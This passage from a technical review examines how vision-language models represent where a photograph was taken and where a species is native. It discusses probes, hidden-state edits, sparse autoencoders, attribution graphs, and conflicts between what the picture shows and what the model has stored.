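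They then trained a ridge-regression probe, like the one for place names, on each layer. For the vision-language models, they used the hidden state at the last token of the input. At each model's best layer, the average $R^2$ over all kinds of photograph was 0.51 for LLaVA, 0.48 for the large CLIP model, 0.44 for the best Gemma 3 and 0.40 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL. Only one vision-only model, the 7-billion-parameter Web-SSL DINO, exceeded 0.3. With LLaVA, the probe scored 0.80 on streets and 0.75 on landmarks, but only 0.17 on objects.

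The errors are large even when the score is high. For landmarks, half of the predictions from LLaVA were off by more than 1,030 km. The median error was 799 km in Europe, where most of the landmarks were, but 5,033 km in South America and 7,140 km in Oceania.

Captions appear to explain much of the advantage of models trained with text. MetaCLIP and Web-SSL DINO trained on the same collection of web images, but only MetaCLIP used the captions. With 300 million parameters each, MetaCLIP scored 0.70 on landmarks and Web-SSL DINO scored 0.26. Even with 7 billion parameters, Web-SSL DINO reached only 0.56. Captions often name places, so a model can learn to associate a style of street with "Lisbon". MetaCLIP also trained for more steps, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

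Some of the models may have seen these Flickr photographs, with their captions, during training. Locatelli and colleagues removed the roughly 9% of photographs whose captions contained a country's name or coordinates, and no score fell by more than 0.025. But captions that named only a city or national park could have remained, so the check doesn't rule out memorisation.

### Birds, insects and other animals

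Two of the clusters contain animals, one for birds and insects and the other for larger animals. The table gives $R^2$ for ten of the models.

| Model | Birds and insects | Larger animals | Average, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-large (vision only) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DINOv2-giant (vision only) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO 7B (vision only) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| CLIP-base | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
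| CLIP-large | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| MetaCLIP-huge | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

These are weak signals. An $R^2$ of 0.34 means the probe's root-mean-square error is 81% ($\sqrt{1-0.34}$) of the error from guessing the average location every time. For LLaVA's streets, the figure is 45%.

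Recognising a species may help a model infer location, because many species live in only part of the world. Web-SSL DINO's average score is more than twice ViT-large's, yet the two tie on birds and insects, and ViT-large is slightly ahead on flowers (0.15 to 0.14). ViT-large learned by sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories, which include many kinds of animal and plant, and this might explain why it does unusually well on wildlife. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't test this explanation.

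The cluster of larger animals may also include many pets, farm animals and zoo animals. A photograph of a dog could have been taken almost anywhere, so recognising the species would help less to locate the photograph.

### Why the signal fades without a question

In the vision-only models, $R^2$ rose with depth and was usually highest in the last layers. In vision-language models given only a picture, it rose at first, then levelled off or fell. In Gemma, it fell through the later layers and sometimes became negative. In LLaVA, some of the signal disappeared between the encoder and the backbone.

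The large CLIP model scores nearly the same as LLaVA, so much of the location that a probe reads from LLaVA may come directly from its CLIP encoder. Location that comes from the encoder would not be evidence of a stored native range, which is probably in the backbone.

When Locatelli and colleagues asked each model to guess the latitude and longitude, Gemma's scores fell much less than without the question, LLaVA's rose through the backbone, and Qwen's reached 0.88 on landmarks. Asking for the city and country, or just "Where is this photo?", also helped on average. Adding twenty random tokens did not, so the improvement depends on the content of the added text.

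The researchers suggest that without a geographic question, the models prioritize location less because generating text doesn't require it. Another possible explanation is that the probe reads only the last token, where the later layers prepare the model's next word. The location may still be present at other visual tokens, which the probe doesn't read. A question about location could lead attention heads to move that information to the last token.

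The 0.88 may also partly reflect the answer Qwen is about to give. By the later layers, Qwen is about to write a pair of coordinates, so the probe could be reading numbers that Qwen has already chosen. That would still show that Qwen can work out where a landmark is, but the same information might be absent when Qwen is only describing the picture.

### Moving a pyramid to Rome

To test whether a model uses the location that a probe reads, Locatelli and colleagues edited hidden states in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They first looked for the dimensions that mattered most to the probe, which gives a weight to each of the 2,048 dimensions in this model's hidden states. Across five models, a probe restricted to the 40% of dimensions with the largest weights scored nearly as well as one that used them all. In the two Qwen models, a probe using only the top 10% reached 90% of the best score.

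Even 10% is about 205 numbers, which is a lot for two coordinates. The researchers don't report the score for a random 10%, which might also do fairly well because hidden states often contain redundant information.

For the edit, they took a source picture and a target picture and replaced part of the source's hidden state:

$$\tilde h_i=\begin{cases}h_i^{\text{target}} & \text{if } i \text{ is among the top dimensions}\\ h_i^{\text{source}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

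With the Step Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt as the source, the Trevi Fountain as the target and half of the dimensions replaced, the model kept the pyramid's name but changed its location, writing, "The image depicts the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy".

This result was unusual. The researchers repeated the edit on 208 pairs of famous places, using only source pictures that the model had located correctly. The last column of the table shows the results of replacing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions.

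| Share replaced | Kept the source's name | Gave the target's location | Did both | Did both, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 12% | 78% | 11% | 6% |
| 70% | 5% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| 100% | 3% | 97% | 3% | 3% |

At the setting used for the pyramid, about four of the 208 edits succeeded. The best setting gave about 23 successes, compared with about 12 for random dimensions. Exact text matching lowers these counts because even a small misspelling is a failure. It may also produce some false successes. Copying the whole state should leave nothing of the source, yet 3% of those edits still counted as doing both.

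The ranking of dimensions did matter. Replacing the top 60% changed the location in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for a random 60%. But replacing the top dimensions also erased the source's name more often, so they may carry much of the landmark's identity along with its location. The name stayed and the location changed in 11% of cases, close to the roughly 9% (0.12 × 0.78) expected if the two were independent.

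Individual examples show the same mixing. One edit made the model place Cologne Cathedral in Paris but also call it Notre-Dame. Editing the same share of dimensions didn't make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Cologne. Other edits produced a "Taji Palace" in Rome and a mosque in "Istanbul, Italy". As the text got longer, the model sometimes repeated itself or blended the two places.

According to the published formula, the edit changes only one hidden state, at the last token after the first layer. Replacing that whole state made the model give the target's location 97% of the time. A single early state shouldn't have this much control over the description if Qwen works like LLaVA-1.5, which Cohen and colleagues found depends on its visual tokens well into the middle layers. Qwen may work differently, or the edit may have covered more positions than the formula indicates.

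A more selective edit is possible, because a linear probe reads only two directions in the hidden state, one for latitude and one for longitude. If the columns of $W$ are those directions, an experimenter could use

$$\tilde h=h_{\text{source}}+W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top(h_{\text{target}}-h_{\text{source}}).$$

The probe would then read the target's coordinates exactly, while everything at right angles to the two directions stayed the same. If the model still put the pyramid in Egypt, it probably wasn't using the directions the probe found.

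If the image shows a landmark, even a perfect edit of this kind would leave it unclear whether the photo location or the recalled fact had changed. A photo of a zoo tiger can distinguish the two, because an edit from Berlin to Mumbai should change the model's answer about where the picture was taken but not its answer about where tigers are native.

### What scenery alone gives away

A probe that locates an animal photograph may be relying on the road, the buildings or the vegetation. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026) show how much such surroundings reveal. They asked nine vision-language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters which country a street-level picture came from, and compared the results across kinds of scenery. They kept only pictures that three models all assigned to the same category.

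The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on two collections. GeoGuessr-50k consists of Google Street View screenshots from 124 countries, and OSV5M consists of photographs from 219 countries and territories.

| Scenery | GeoGuessr-50k, correct | Pictures | OSV5M, correct | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 74.6% | 8,446 | 54.6% | 5,910 |
| Mediterranean | 73.8% | 1,514 | 53.1% | 96 |
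| Arid | 60.5% | 1,646 | 39.1% | 8,304 |
| Tundra | 52.3% | 109 | 52.5% | 785 |
| Boreal | 52.1% | 1,607 | 69.8% | 569 |
| Tropical | 43.6% | 78 | 19.0% | 2,337 |

Boreal forest was among the hardest kinds of scenery in the first collection and the easiest in the second. The researchers attribute the difference to geography, since northern forests lie in a few countries with distinctive infrastructure, while tropical regions span dozens of countries that look alike. The mix of countries in each collection also matters. The United States accounts for about a fifth of GeoGuessr-50k, so guessing it is often correct. The 43.6% figure for tropical scenes comes from only 78 pictures.

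These pictures contain more than natural scenery. On GeoGuessr-50k, the same model scored 83.8% in towns and 68.5% in the countryside, but even a rural photograph may show a road sign. The 19.0% for tropical scenes in OSV5M is probably closer to how a model would score on photographs of orangutans in dense forest, although a model that can't name the country might still recognise the continent.

Scenery can also affect which animal a model recognises. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP on images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy was 74.5% on average but 51.3% for the worst combination of bird and background.

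A model could locate many wildlife photographs fairly well from the species alone. Chasmai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with sound recordings in *Bioacoustic Geolocation*. Choosing a location from the predicted range of the labelled species gave a median error of 1,263 km, compared with 7,475 km for a random location from the training data. About 72% of the range-based guesses were within 2,500 km. Knowing ten species that live at the same spot reduced the median error to 325 km. A model that recognises several tree species behind a monkey could therefore narrow the location further.

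An $R^2$ of 0.3 or 0.4 on animal photographs could therefore come mainly from the animal, mainly from the surroundings or from both.

### Separating the animal from its surroundings

In CLIP-type encoders, the two contributions may simply add up. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds and compared the encoder's vector for each composite with the sum of the vectors for its two parts. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.66 for DINOv2. If the vectors add in this way, a linear probe's reading splits as well:

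$$W^\top v_{\text{scene}}\approx c\,\big(W^\top v_{\text{animal}}+W^\top v_{\text{background}}\big),$$

where $c$ rescales the sum and is a little over one half when the two parts have similar vectors. The probe's answer would then be roughly the average of where the animal suggests and where the background suggests.

However, the similarity scores need a baseline, because encoders tend to give all natural images similar vectors. If every pair of images had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the vector of an unrelated third image would have a similarity of 0.84 to the sum of the other two vectors.

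Comparing images of one species in a zoo and in the wild would directly test whether a location probe relies on the animal's species or its surroundings. For *GorillaWatch*, Schall, Knöfel and colleagues (2025) assembled videos of five western lowland gorillas at the Berlin Zoo and of 135 in Odzala-Kokoua National Park in the Republic of Congo. An experimenter could train a probe on photographs of other species in the wild, then apply it to frames from both sets. The probe should place the zoo gorillas in Germany if it relies on surroundings, in central Africa if it relies on species, and in the Sahara, in southern Libya, if it averages the two. Berlin and the park are at nearly the same longitude, so only the latitude would distinguish these outcomes.

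The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to location. The zoo videos come from other cameras and show smaller faces, sometimes with glass in the scene. Such differences could affect the result. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that CLIP does worse on animals in unusual surroundings even after the background is removed, so the photographs of the animals themselves must differ too. Pasting the zoo gorillas onto forest backgrounds and the wild ones onto zoo backgrounds would control for this.

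An experimenter could go further by pasting one gorilla onto many random backgrounds and averaging the image vectors. Zaazou and Thomas found that the variation due to backgrounds shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of backgrounds, while the object's contribution remains. If a probe still placed the gorilla's average vector nearer to Africa than it placed an orangutan's, the difference would have to come from the animals.

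The opposite control is to keep the scenery and remove the animal. In *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) pair 5,070 camera-trap videos of chimpanzees with chimpanzee-free videos from the same cameras. They built the pairs to study behaviour, and models trained only on the empty videos reached at least 65% of the score of models trained on videos with chimpanzees. To study location, one could compare a probe's predictions for the two videos in each pair. The researchers hide the cameras' coordinates to protect the apes, so the probe would have to predict something coarser, such as the country.

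Plants allow a test in which the photo location stays fixed and the native range varies. *Automated detection of wild and cultivated plants in citizen science records* (Botella, Mangachena and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,491 iNaturalist records of 12 introduced species in Cape Town, including the Canary Island date palm and the weeping bottlebrush, which is native to Australia. A probe that reads the photo location should place all of these pictures in South Africa, while one influenced by native range should place the palm closer to the Canary Islands and the bottlebrush closer to Australia. The test could also compare wild and cultivated plants of the same species, but the "cultivated" tag that iNaturalist users can add is not reliable enough to separate them. It was correct only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for the study's best classifier.

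Two other methods could help identify the cue behind a particular reading. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) finds the regions of a picture that influence a location model and divides them into separate objects. *Towards Interpretable Geo-localization* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a location model to pass its information through named concepts such as "tropical climate" and "cathedral". Both methods are for models built to predict where a photograph was taken, so researchers would have to adapt them to a general vision-language model.

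Since a question changes what information reaches the last token, the zoo test should also use two prompts, "Where was this photo taken?" and "Where is this animal native to?" An experimenter could train one probe on photo locations after the first question and another on the centres of native ranges after the second, leaving gorillas out of both training sets. If the first probe placed the zoo gorillas in Germany and the second placed them in central Africa, the model would be representing the two locations separately. Scenery could explain only the first result, unless the Berlin zoo had planted the enclosure to look like the Congo basin.

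## Features and circuits behind the words of a description

A linear probe finds only the property that a researcher trains it to predict, such as latitude. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders split a model's activity into thousands or millions of features without a chosen property to predict, and researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Researchers can also try to explain why a model wrote a particular word, such as "Europe" in a caption, by following the connections between features.

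### Why single neurons mix meanings

Neurons would be simpler to study than features, and some have a recognisable geographic meaning. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes "region neurons" in a CLIP image encoder. Each responds to things associated with one part of the world, including place names, architecture and wildlife. One for the Northern Hemisphere responds to bears, moose and conifer forests. Such a neuron associates animals with a region, but it doesn't separate an animal's native range from the scenery that usually surrounds it.

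Producing even a common word can involve thousands of neurons. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a version of GPT-J that received pictures through a linear adapter. They used gradients to score how much each MLP neuron contributed to the first noun in a caption. Setting the 6,400 top-scoring neurons to zero lowered that noun's probability by 80% on average, while zeroing 6,400 random neurons hardly changed it. The top-scoring neurons are only 1.4% of the model's MLP neurons, but far too many to inspect by hand for one word. The pictures showed common objects, so the captions needed no stored geographic facts.

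A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated places. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, gave Mistral-7B the names of about 20,000 towns and cities in Italy, the United Kingdom and four US states. For each activation value, they calculated Moran's I, a measure of whether nearby places have similar values:

$$I=\frac{N}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

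Here $x_i$ is the value for place $i$, $N$ is the number of places, and $w_{ij}$ is larger for neighbours. The researchers call the 12,288 values in three layers neurons, and 15% of them had a clear spatial pattern. One neuron's pattern covered more than one region, with high values in New York State and Northern Ireland and values that rose from north to south in Italy.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three continents, with Europe at (1, 0), Asia at (−0.5, 0.87) and Africa at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the same value for Asia and Africa, so its value alone can't distinguish them. But the dot products of the state for Asia with the three directions are about −0.5 for Europe, 1 for Asia and −0.5 for Africa. Setting negative results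 to zero leaves only Asia. If all three continents are active at once, their directions cancel out, so the scheme works only when few concepts are active together.

### Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn these directions from examples. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write a hidden state $x$ as a sum of features:

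$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The encoder direction $e_i$ detects feature $i$, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat x$. The terms $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each state with few features.

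Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. The model therefore represents the bridge in partly the same way whether the input shows it or names it. Turning the feature up also changed what the model wrote in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a public demonstration that Anthropic ran for 24 hours.

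The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only the feature's strongest activations. The feature also activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activity has nothing to do with the bridge, so a label based on the top examples gives false confidence. A feature labelled "tiger" might also be weakly active for leopards, or for anything to do with zoos.

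De Sabbata and colleagues trained a much smaller autoencoder on Mistral's activations for place names. One of its features was active for Wales, but every Welsh prompt contained the word "Wales", so the feature may only detect that word. Another feature was active for southern Italy. This is harder to explain the same way, because the prompts named only the town and its province. A third was high around Venice and Liverpool. Both cities have a history as ports, but the feature was not high in Genoa, another major port.

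Only about 154 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features were ever active; the other 99.53% were zero for every place name. Of the active features, 67 (44%) had a clear spatial pattern, a much higher share than among the neurons. De Sabbata and colleagues interpret the 67, which are only 0.2% of all the features, as a sign that geographic information is diffuse. The autoencoder could use up to 2,048 features per name, far more than were ever active, so this limit had no effect on the finished model. The autoencoder is probably closer to a compressed summary of these place names than to a general list of Mistral's geographic concepts.

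Like a species' range, the southern Italy feature covers an area that crosses provincial borders. But a feature for a region is not a stored fact about a species. To find how a model stores the fact that fire salamanders live in Europe, a researcher would need to find what connects its feature for the salamander to its feature for Europe.

### Building an attribution graph

Transcoders make such connections easier to trace. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. Each transcoder feature therefore has a direction it detects and a direction it adds to the residual stream, like the keys and values in the lookup interpretation of an MLP.

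Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to build an attribution graph, which estimates how the features active on one prompt lead to the next token. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the output of every later MLP as well as the one in their own layer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its active features. Freeze the attention weights and the factors that normalise each hidden state at their values from this run.
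2. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, so that the reconstructed model gives exactly the original output.
3. Make a node for each input token, active feature, error term and likely output token.
4. Calculate the edges between nodes, then remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar meanings by hand.
6. Change the activations of a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

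The edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ is the source's activation multiplied by its linear effect on the target:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the input of a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is then 5 × 0.4 = 2. If a feature for capital cities adds 1.5 and an error node adds 0.5, the total input is 4, and half of it comes from "Texas". The edges add up exactly to the total because freezing attention and normalisation makes everything between two features linear. Attribution patching in the full model gives only an approximation.

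Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. With the default settings, pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Pruning the graph for one prompt about an acronym left 55 nodes.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model didn't rely only on the intermediate step through Texas.

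The researchers then tested the graph in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital, but the example was chosen from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report getting satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

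Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, extended the test to all 50 US states in Gemma-2-2B, a small text model. They grouped features automatically and tried to change the model's answer for each state to the capital of every other state. This worked for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features. It worked for only 4.2% when they chose features by their influence in the graph and ignored their meanings, so the meanings mattered.

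The 72.8% is based on the best result Birardi and Paulo got for each pair after trying features for the city, the state, the capital and combinations of them, at various strengths. It doesn't measure how often the model used the state as an intermediate step, because a swap that inserts features for Sacramento may do little more than supply the answer. The same method redirected only 18.9% of answers about painters' first names, so its success with capitals may not carry over to species' ranges.

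### A sea otter and the Pacific coast

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, whose encoder supplies 256 visual tokens per image. They trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers, using text, captioned pictures and questions about images. Each transcoder could use 48 features per token. To label a feature, they looked at the pictures and text that activated it most, along with heat maps of where the encoder's attention fell. Collecting the examples needed to label a graph of about 1,000 features took 20 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

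One of their graphs comes closer than any other known evidence to showing a circuit for a species' range. The model was completing a caption that identified a sea otter. Some of the active features also responded to sea lions, which look similar, and others to animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs. Yang and colleagues also found what they call a knowledge feature for a geographical range, the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters mainly live.

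If the label is right, the model may retrieve an animal's geographic range when it identifies the animal, even when prompted only for its name. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes suggested something similar for places. But the feature could instead respond to coastal scenery, or to any animal of the North Pacific. Yang and colleagues added 30 sea otter images when labelling features for this graph, which could make a general coastal feature look more specific to the otter's range. They report no experiment that changes this feature, so it isn't known whether the feature affects what the model writes.

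Further tests could check whether the feature stays active for a sea otter in an aquarium and for the animal's name without a picture, but does not activate strongly for a river otter photographed on the California coast. Researchers could then ask the model where the pictured sea otter is native to, and suppress the feature while it answers. If the model stopped mentioning the Pacific but still named the animal correctly, the feature would probably be part of how the model recalls the sea otter's range.

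Yang and colleagues intervened in another circuit. With a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", they suppressed visual features for Mars and activated features from a graph for Earth. Later features and the output changed to match Earth. However, they intervened in the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, whereas Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model they were studying. Yang and colleagues assessed the changes by inspection and give no success rate. The experiment shows that the transcoder features can control the altered model, but it is weaker evidence about Gemma itself.

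In these graphs, features that combined an object's appearance with its meaning emerged only around layer 20, well over halfway through the model. Venhoff and colleagues' probes identified pictures from the first layers in the larger Gemma 3 12B, but both results can be right because a probe can learn to recognise a category from purely visual features.

The researchers also traced a wrong answer, in which the model was shown a hand with six fingers and completed "The number of fingers in the image is" with "5". Visual features for a hand activated features for the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six. They suggest that the encoder represented the extra finger too weakly or that the model ignored it. A caption could get a moth's range wrong in a similar way if features for moths in general promoted "Europe", whatever species the picture showed.

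### Linking a word to patches of the picture

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, used the same model to ask which parts of a picture support each word of a caption. Their score for a possible next word with logit $y$ adds up the contributions of all features $i$ in all layers $l$:

$$S=\sum_{l,i} f_i^{(l)}\left(d_i^{(l)}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h^{(l)}}\right).$$

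Here $f_i^{(l)}$ is a feature's activation, $d_i^{(l)}$ is the direction it adds, and $h^{(l)}$ is the MLP's output. Adding the contributions at each visual token gives a score for the corresponding image patch. The researchers then zeroed the one, five or ten highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the word's probability.

When a caption word was a noun or adjective, removing the image patches chosen with transcoders lowered its probability more than removing those chosen with sparse autoencoders. The transcoder patches also matched the described objects better. Damianos and colleagues show this in examples and don't give an average, so the typical size of the effect is unknown.

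As a control, they paired pictures with questions that didn't need them, such as "What is the capital of France?" Removing the top patches then had almost no effect. This control is useful for studying species' ranges because the capital of France is also a stored fact. In "a fire salamander, an amphibian native to Europe", removing the salamander's patches should make "salamander" less likely, but it may have little effect on "Europe" unless the caption gives the range before the name. Either result would need cautious interpretation, because Gemma's visual tokens exchange information and the zeroed patches may not be the only ones that identify the animal.

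Damianos and colleagues also tested whether they could detect hallucinations, answers with content that the picture doesn't support, from the shape of a graph. They used 150 responses, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated and 50 as correct. On average, the paths in hallucinated responses covered slightly shorter distances between tokens (64.5 positions compared with 69.6), and activity was slightly more concentrated in the strongest feature (5.3% compared with 5.0%).

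A classifier using five such measurements scored an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated response above a random correct one 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is too weak to judge individual captions, and differences in question or answer length could explain part of the score. The measurements also describe a graph's structure, not whether its facts are true. The words "native to Europe" might be correct yet have few links to the picture, so few links wouldn't show that the model had invented them.

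The features remain hard to label. Of the 40,960 in each layer, only four were active for just one kind of token in a set of captions, while just over half were active for 21 to 100 kinds. Requiring a single kind of token is a strict test, since a good feature for dogs should respond to both "dog" and "puppy". Rare tokens activated about 40% more features than common ones, so the graph for an obscure species might be especially complicated.

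### A possible graph for "native to Europe"

The following graph is a hypothesis, not a published result. Suppose Gemma describes a photograph as "a fire salamander, an amphibian native to Europe". Each attribution graph explains one token, so this sentence needs at least two. In the graph for the name, patches showing black skin and yellow markings would activate visual features, which would activate features for the fire salamander. In the graph for "Europe", several routes could contribute:

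| Source | Likely contribution |
|---|---|
| The name "fire salamander" | Activates features for the species, then for Europe |
| The words "native to" | Promote many regions and countries |
| Patches showing the animal | Activate some of the same species features |
| Patches showing a beech forest | Activate features for European scenery |
| The general idea of a salamander | Promotes places that texts often link with salamanders |

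The spotted salamander of eastern North America would make a good comparison because it is also dark with yellow markings. An experimenter could replace the fire salamander features with spotted salamander features from another run. If the model then wrote "North America", that would be evidence that it gets the location from the species, particularly if its description of the forest didn't change. If it kept writing "Europe" until the experimenter removed the forest patches, it probably got the location from the scenery.

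### What the graph can't show

A graph computed with attention frozen doesn't show why attention heads moved one piece of information rather than another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model selected that option. Graphs for questions about species' ranges could have the same gap. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads often extract the requested fact from a subject's name, so a graph might show a strong edge from "fire salamander" to "Europe" without showing why the heads copied the continent rather than, say, the animal's colour. Because transcoders replace only MLPs, any part of the fact stored in the heads' own weights would also remain unexplained.

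Graphs normally include only active features, but inactive ones can matter. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for well-known people and things suppress other features that make the model decline to answer. To understand why a model states a geographic range for an invented moth, a researcher might need to find out why the model's "can't answer" features were inactive. Comparing the graph with one for a real moth could help.

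A concept can also be split among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Similarly, "Europe" might depend on one set of features in captions about salamanders and another in captions about moths, so suppressing the first set would leave the second unaffected.

The error nodes may be the most serious problem for obscure species. They affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, features carried 61% of the influence from input to output with a cross-layer transcoder but only 37% with separate transcoders for each layer, the kind that both Gemma 3 studies used. A transcoder trained on common objects may have no feature for a rare moth. The graph could then trace "Europe" back to an error node, even if the model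 had recognised the moth and recalled its range.

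## When the picture and the stored fact disagree

In the hypothetical fire salamander caption, the animal, the beech forest and the stored fact all favour "Europe". In a photograph of a hippopotamus in Colombia, the setting and the stored fact can disagree. Hippos are native to sub-Saharan Africa, but a wild population in Colombia descends from animals that the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar kept in a private zoo. After the model writes "native to", the stored range favours "Africa", while a Colombian flag on a nearby boat favours "South America".

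The model settles such a contest separately at each word, by giving every candidate a logit. If $D$ is the logit of the word that fits the picture minus the logit of the word that fits stored knowledge, then

$$\frac{P(\text{picture's word})}{P(\text{expected word})}=e^{D}.$$

A lead of 1 makes the picture's word 2.7 times as likely as the stored fact's word, and a lead of 5 makes it 148 times as likely. The main experiments on this conflict use recoloured objects and absurd everyday scenes. No known experiment uses a species outside its range, so the claims below about hippos and other animals are inferences.

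### A wolf howling at the sun

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, started with 500 images that violate common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For each image, GPT-4o wrote a neutral, unfinished sentence ("The wolf is howling at the"), some words that would normally complete it and some that fit the picture. The researchers tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma 3 12B. They kept about 430 examples per model after removing those where the word that fit the picture ranked above the usual one even without the picture.

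Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With it, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. In Gemma, "moon" fell from about 100% to 0.02%, while "sun" reached 44%. This made "sun", which matched the picture, about 1.5 times as likely as "moon" in LLaVA-NeXT and 2,200 times as likely in Gemma. Across all the examples, the expected word remained more likely than the one matching the picture only 27% of the time in LLaVA-NeXT and 24% in Gemma.

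Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to find out which components favoured which word. This method converts a component's output into word scores as if the output went straight to the model's final step. Attention layers tended to favour the picture and MLPs tended to favour stored knowledge, most strongly near the end of the model. Only a few attention heads consistently favoured one over the other. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured the picture gave about 60% of their attention to visual tokens, compared with 28% for the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge and 22% for the average head.

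The researchers then changed the attention weights of both groups at the final position:

$$A_{\text{image}}\leftarrow(1-\lambda)A_{\text{image}},\qquad A_{\text{text}}\leftarrow(1+\lambda)A_{\text{text}}.$$

The first change applies to the heads that favour the picture and the second to those that favour stored knowledge. With positive values of $\lambda$, up to 3, the expected word ranked higher in as many as 74% of LLaVA-NeXT's examples. Negative values lowered this to 16%. In Gemma the figure rose to 83%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Changing 100 random heads had no substantial effect, and changing the last three MLPs had a marginal one.

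These heads clearly influence which of the two words ranks higher, but the intervention is drastic. At $\lambda=3$, the first factor is −2, so the heads subtract the information from the picture that they would normally add. The 74% figure is also based on comparing only two words. In LLaVA-NeXT, the expected word's average rank in the whole vocabulary worsened from 3rd to 31st, so in many examples the model would probably have written something else.

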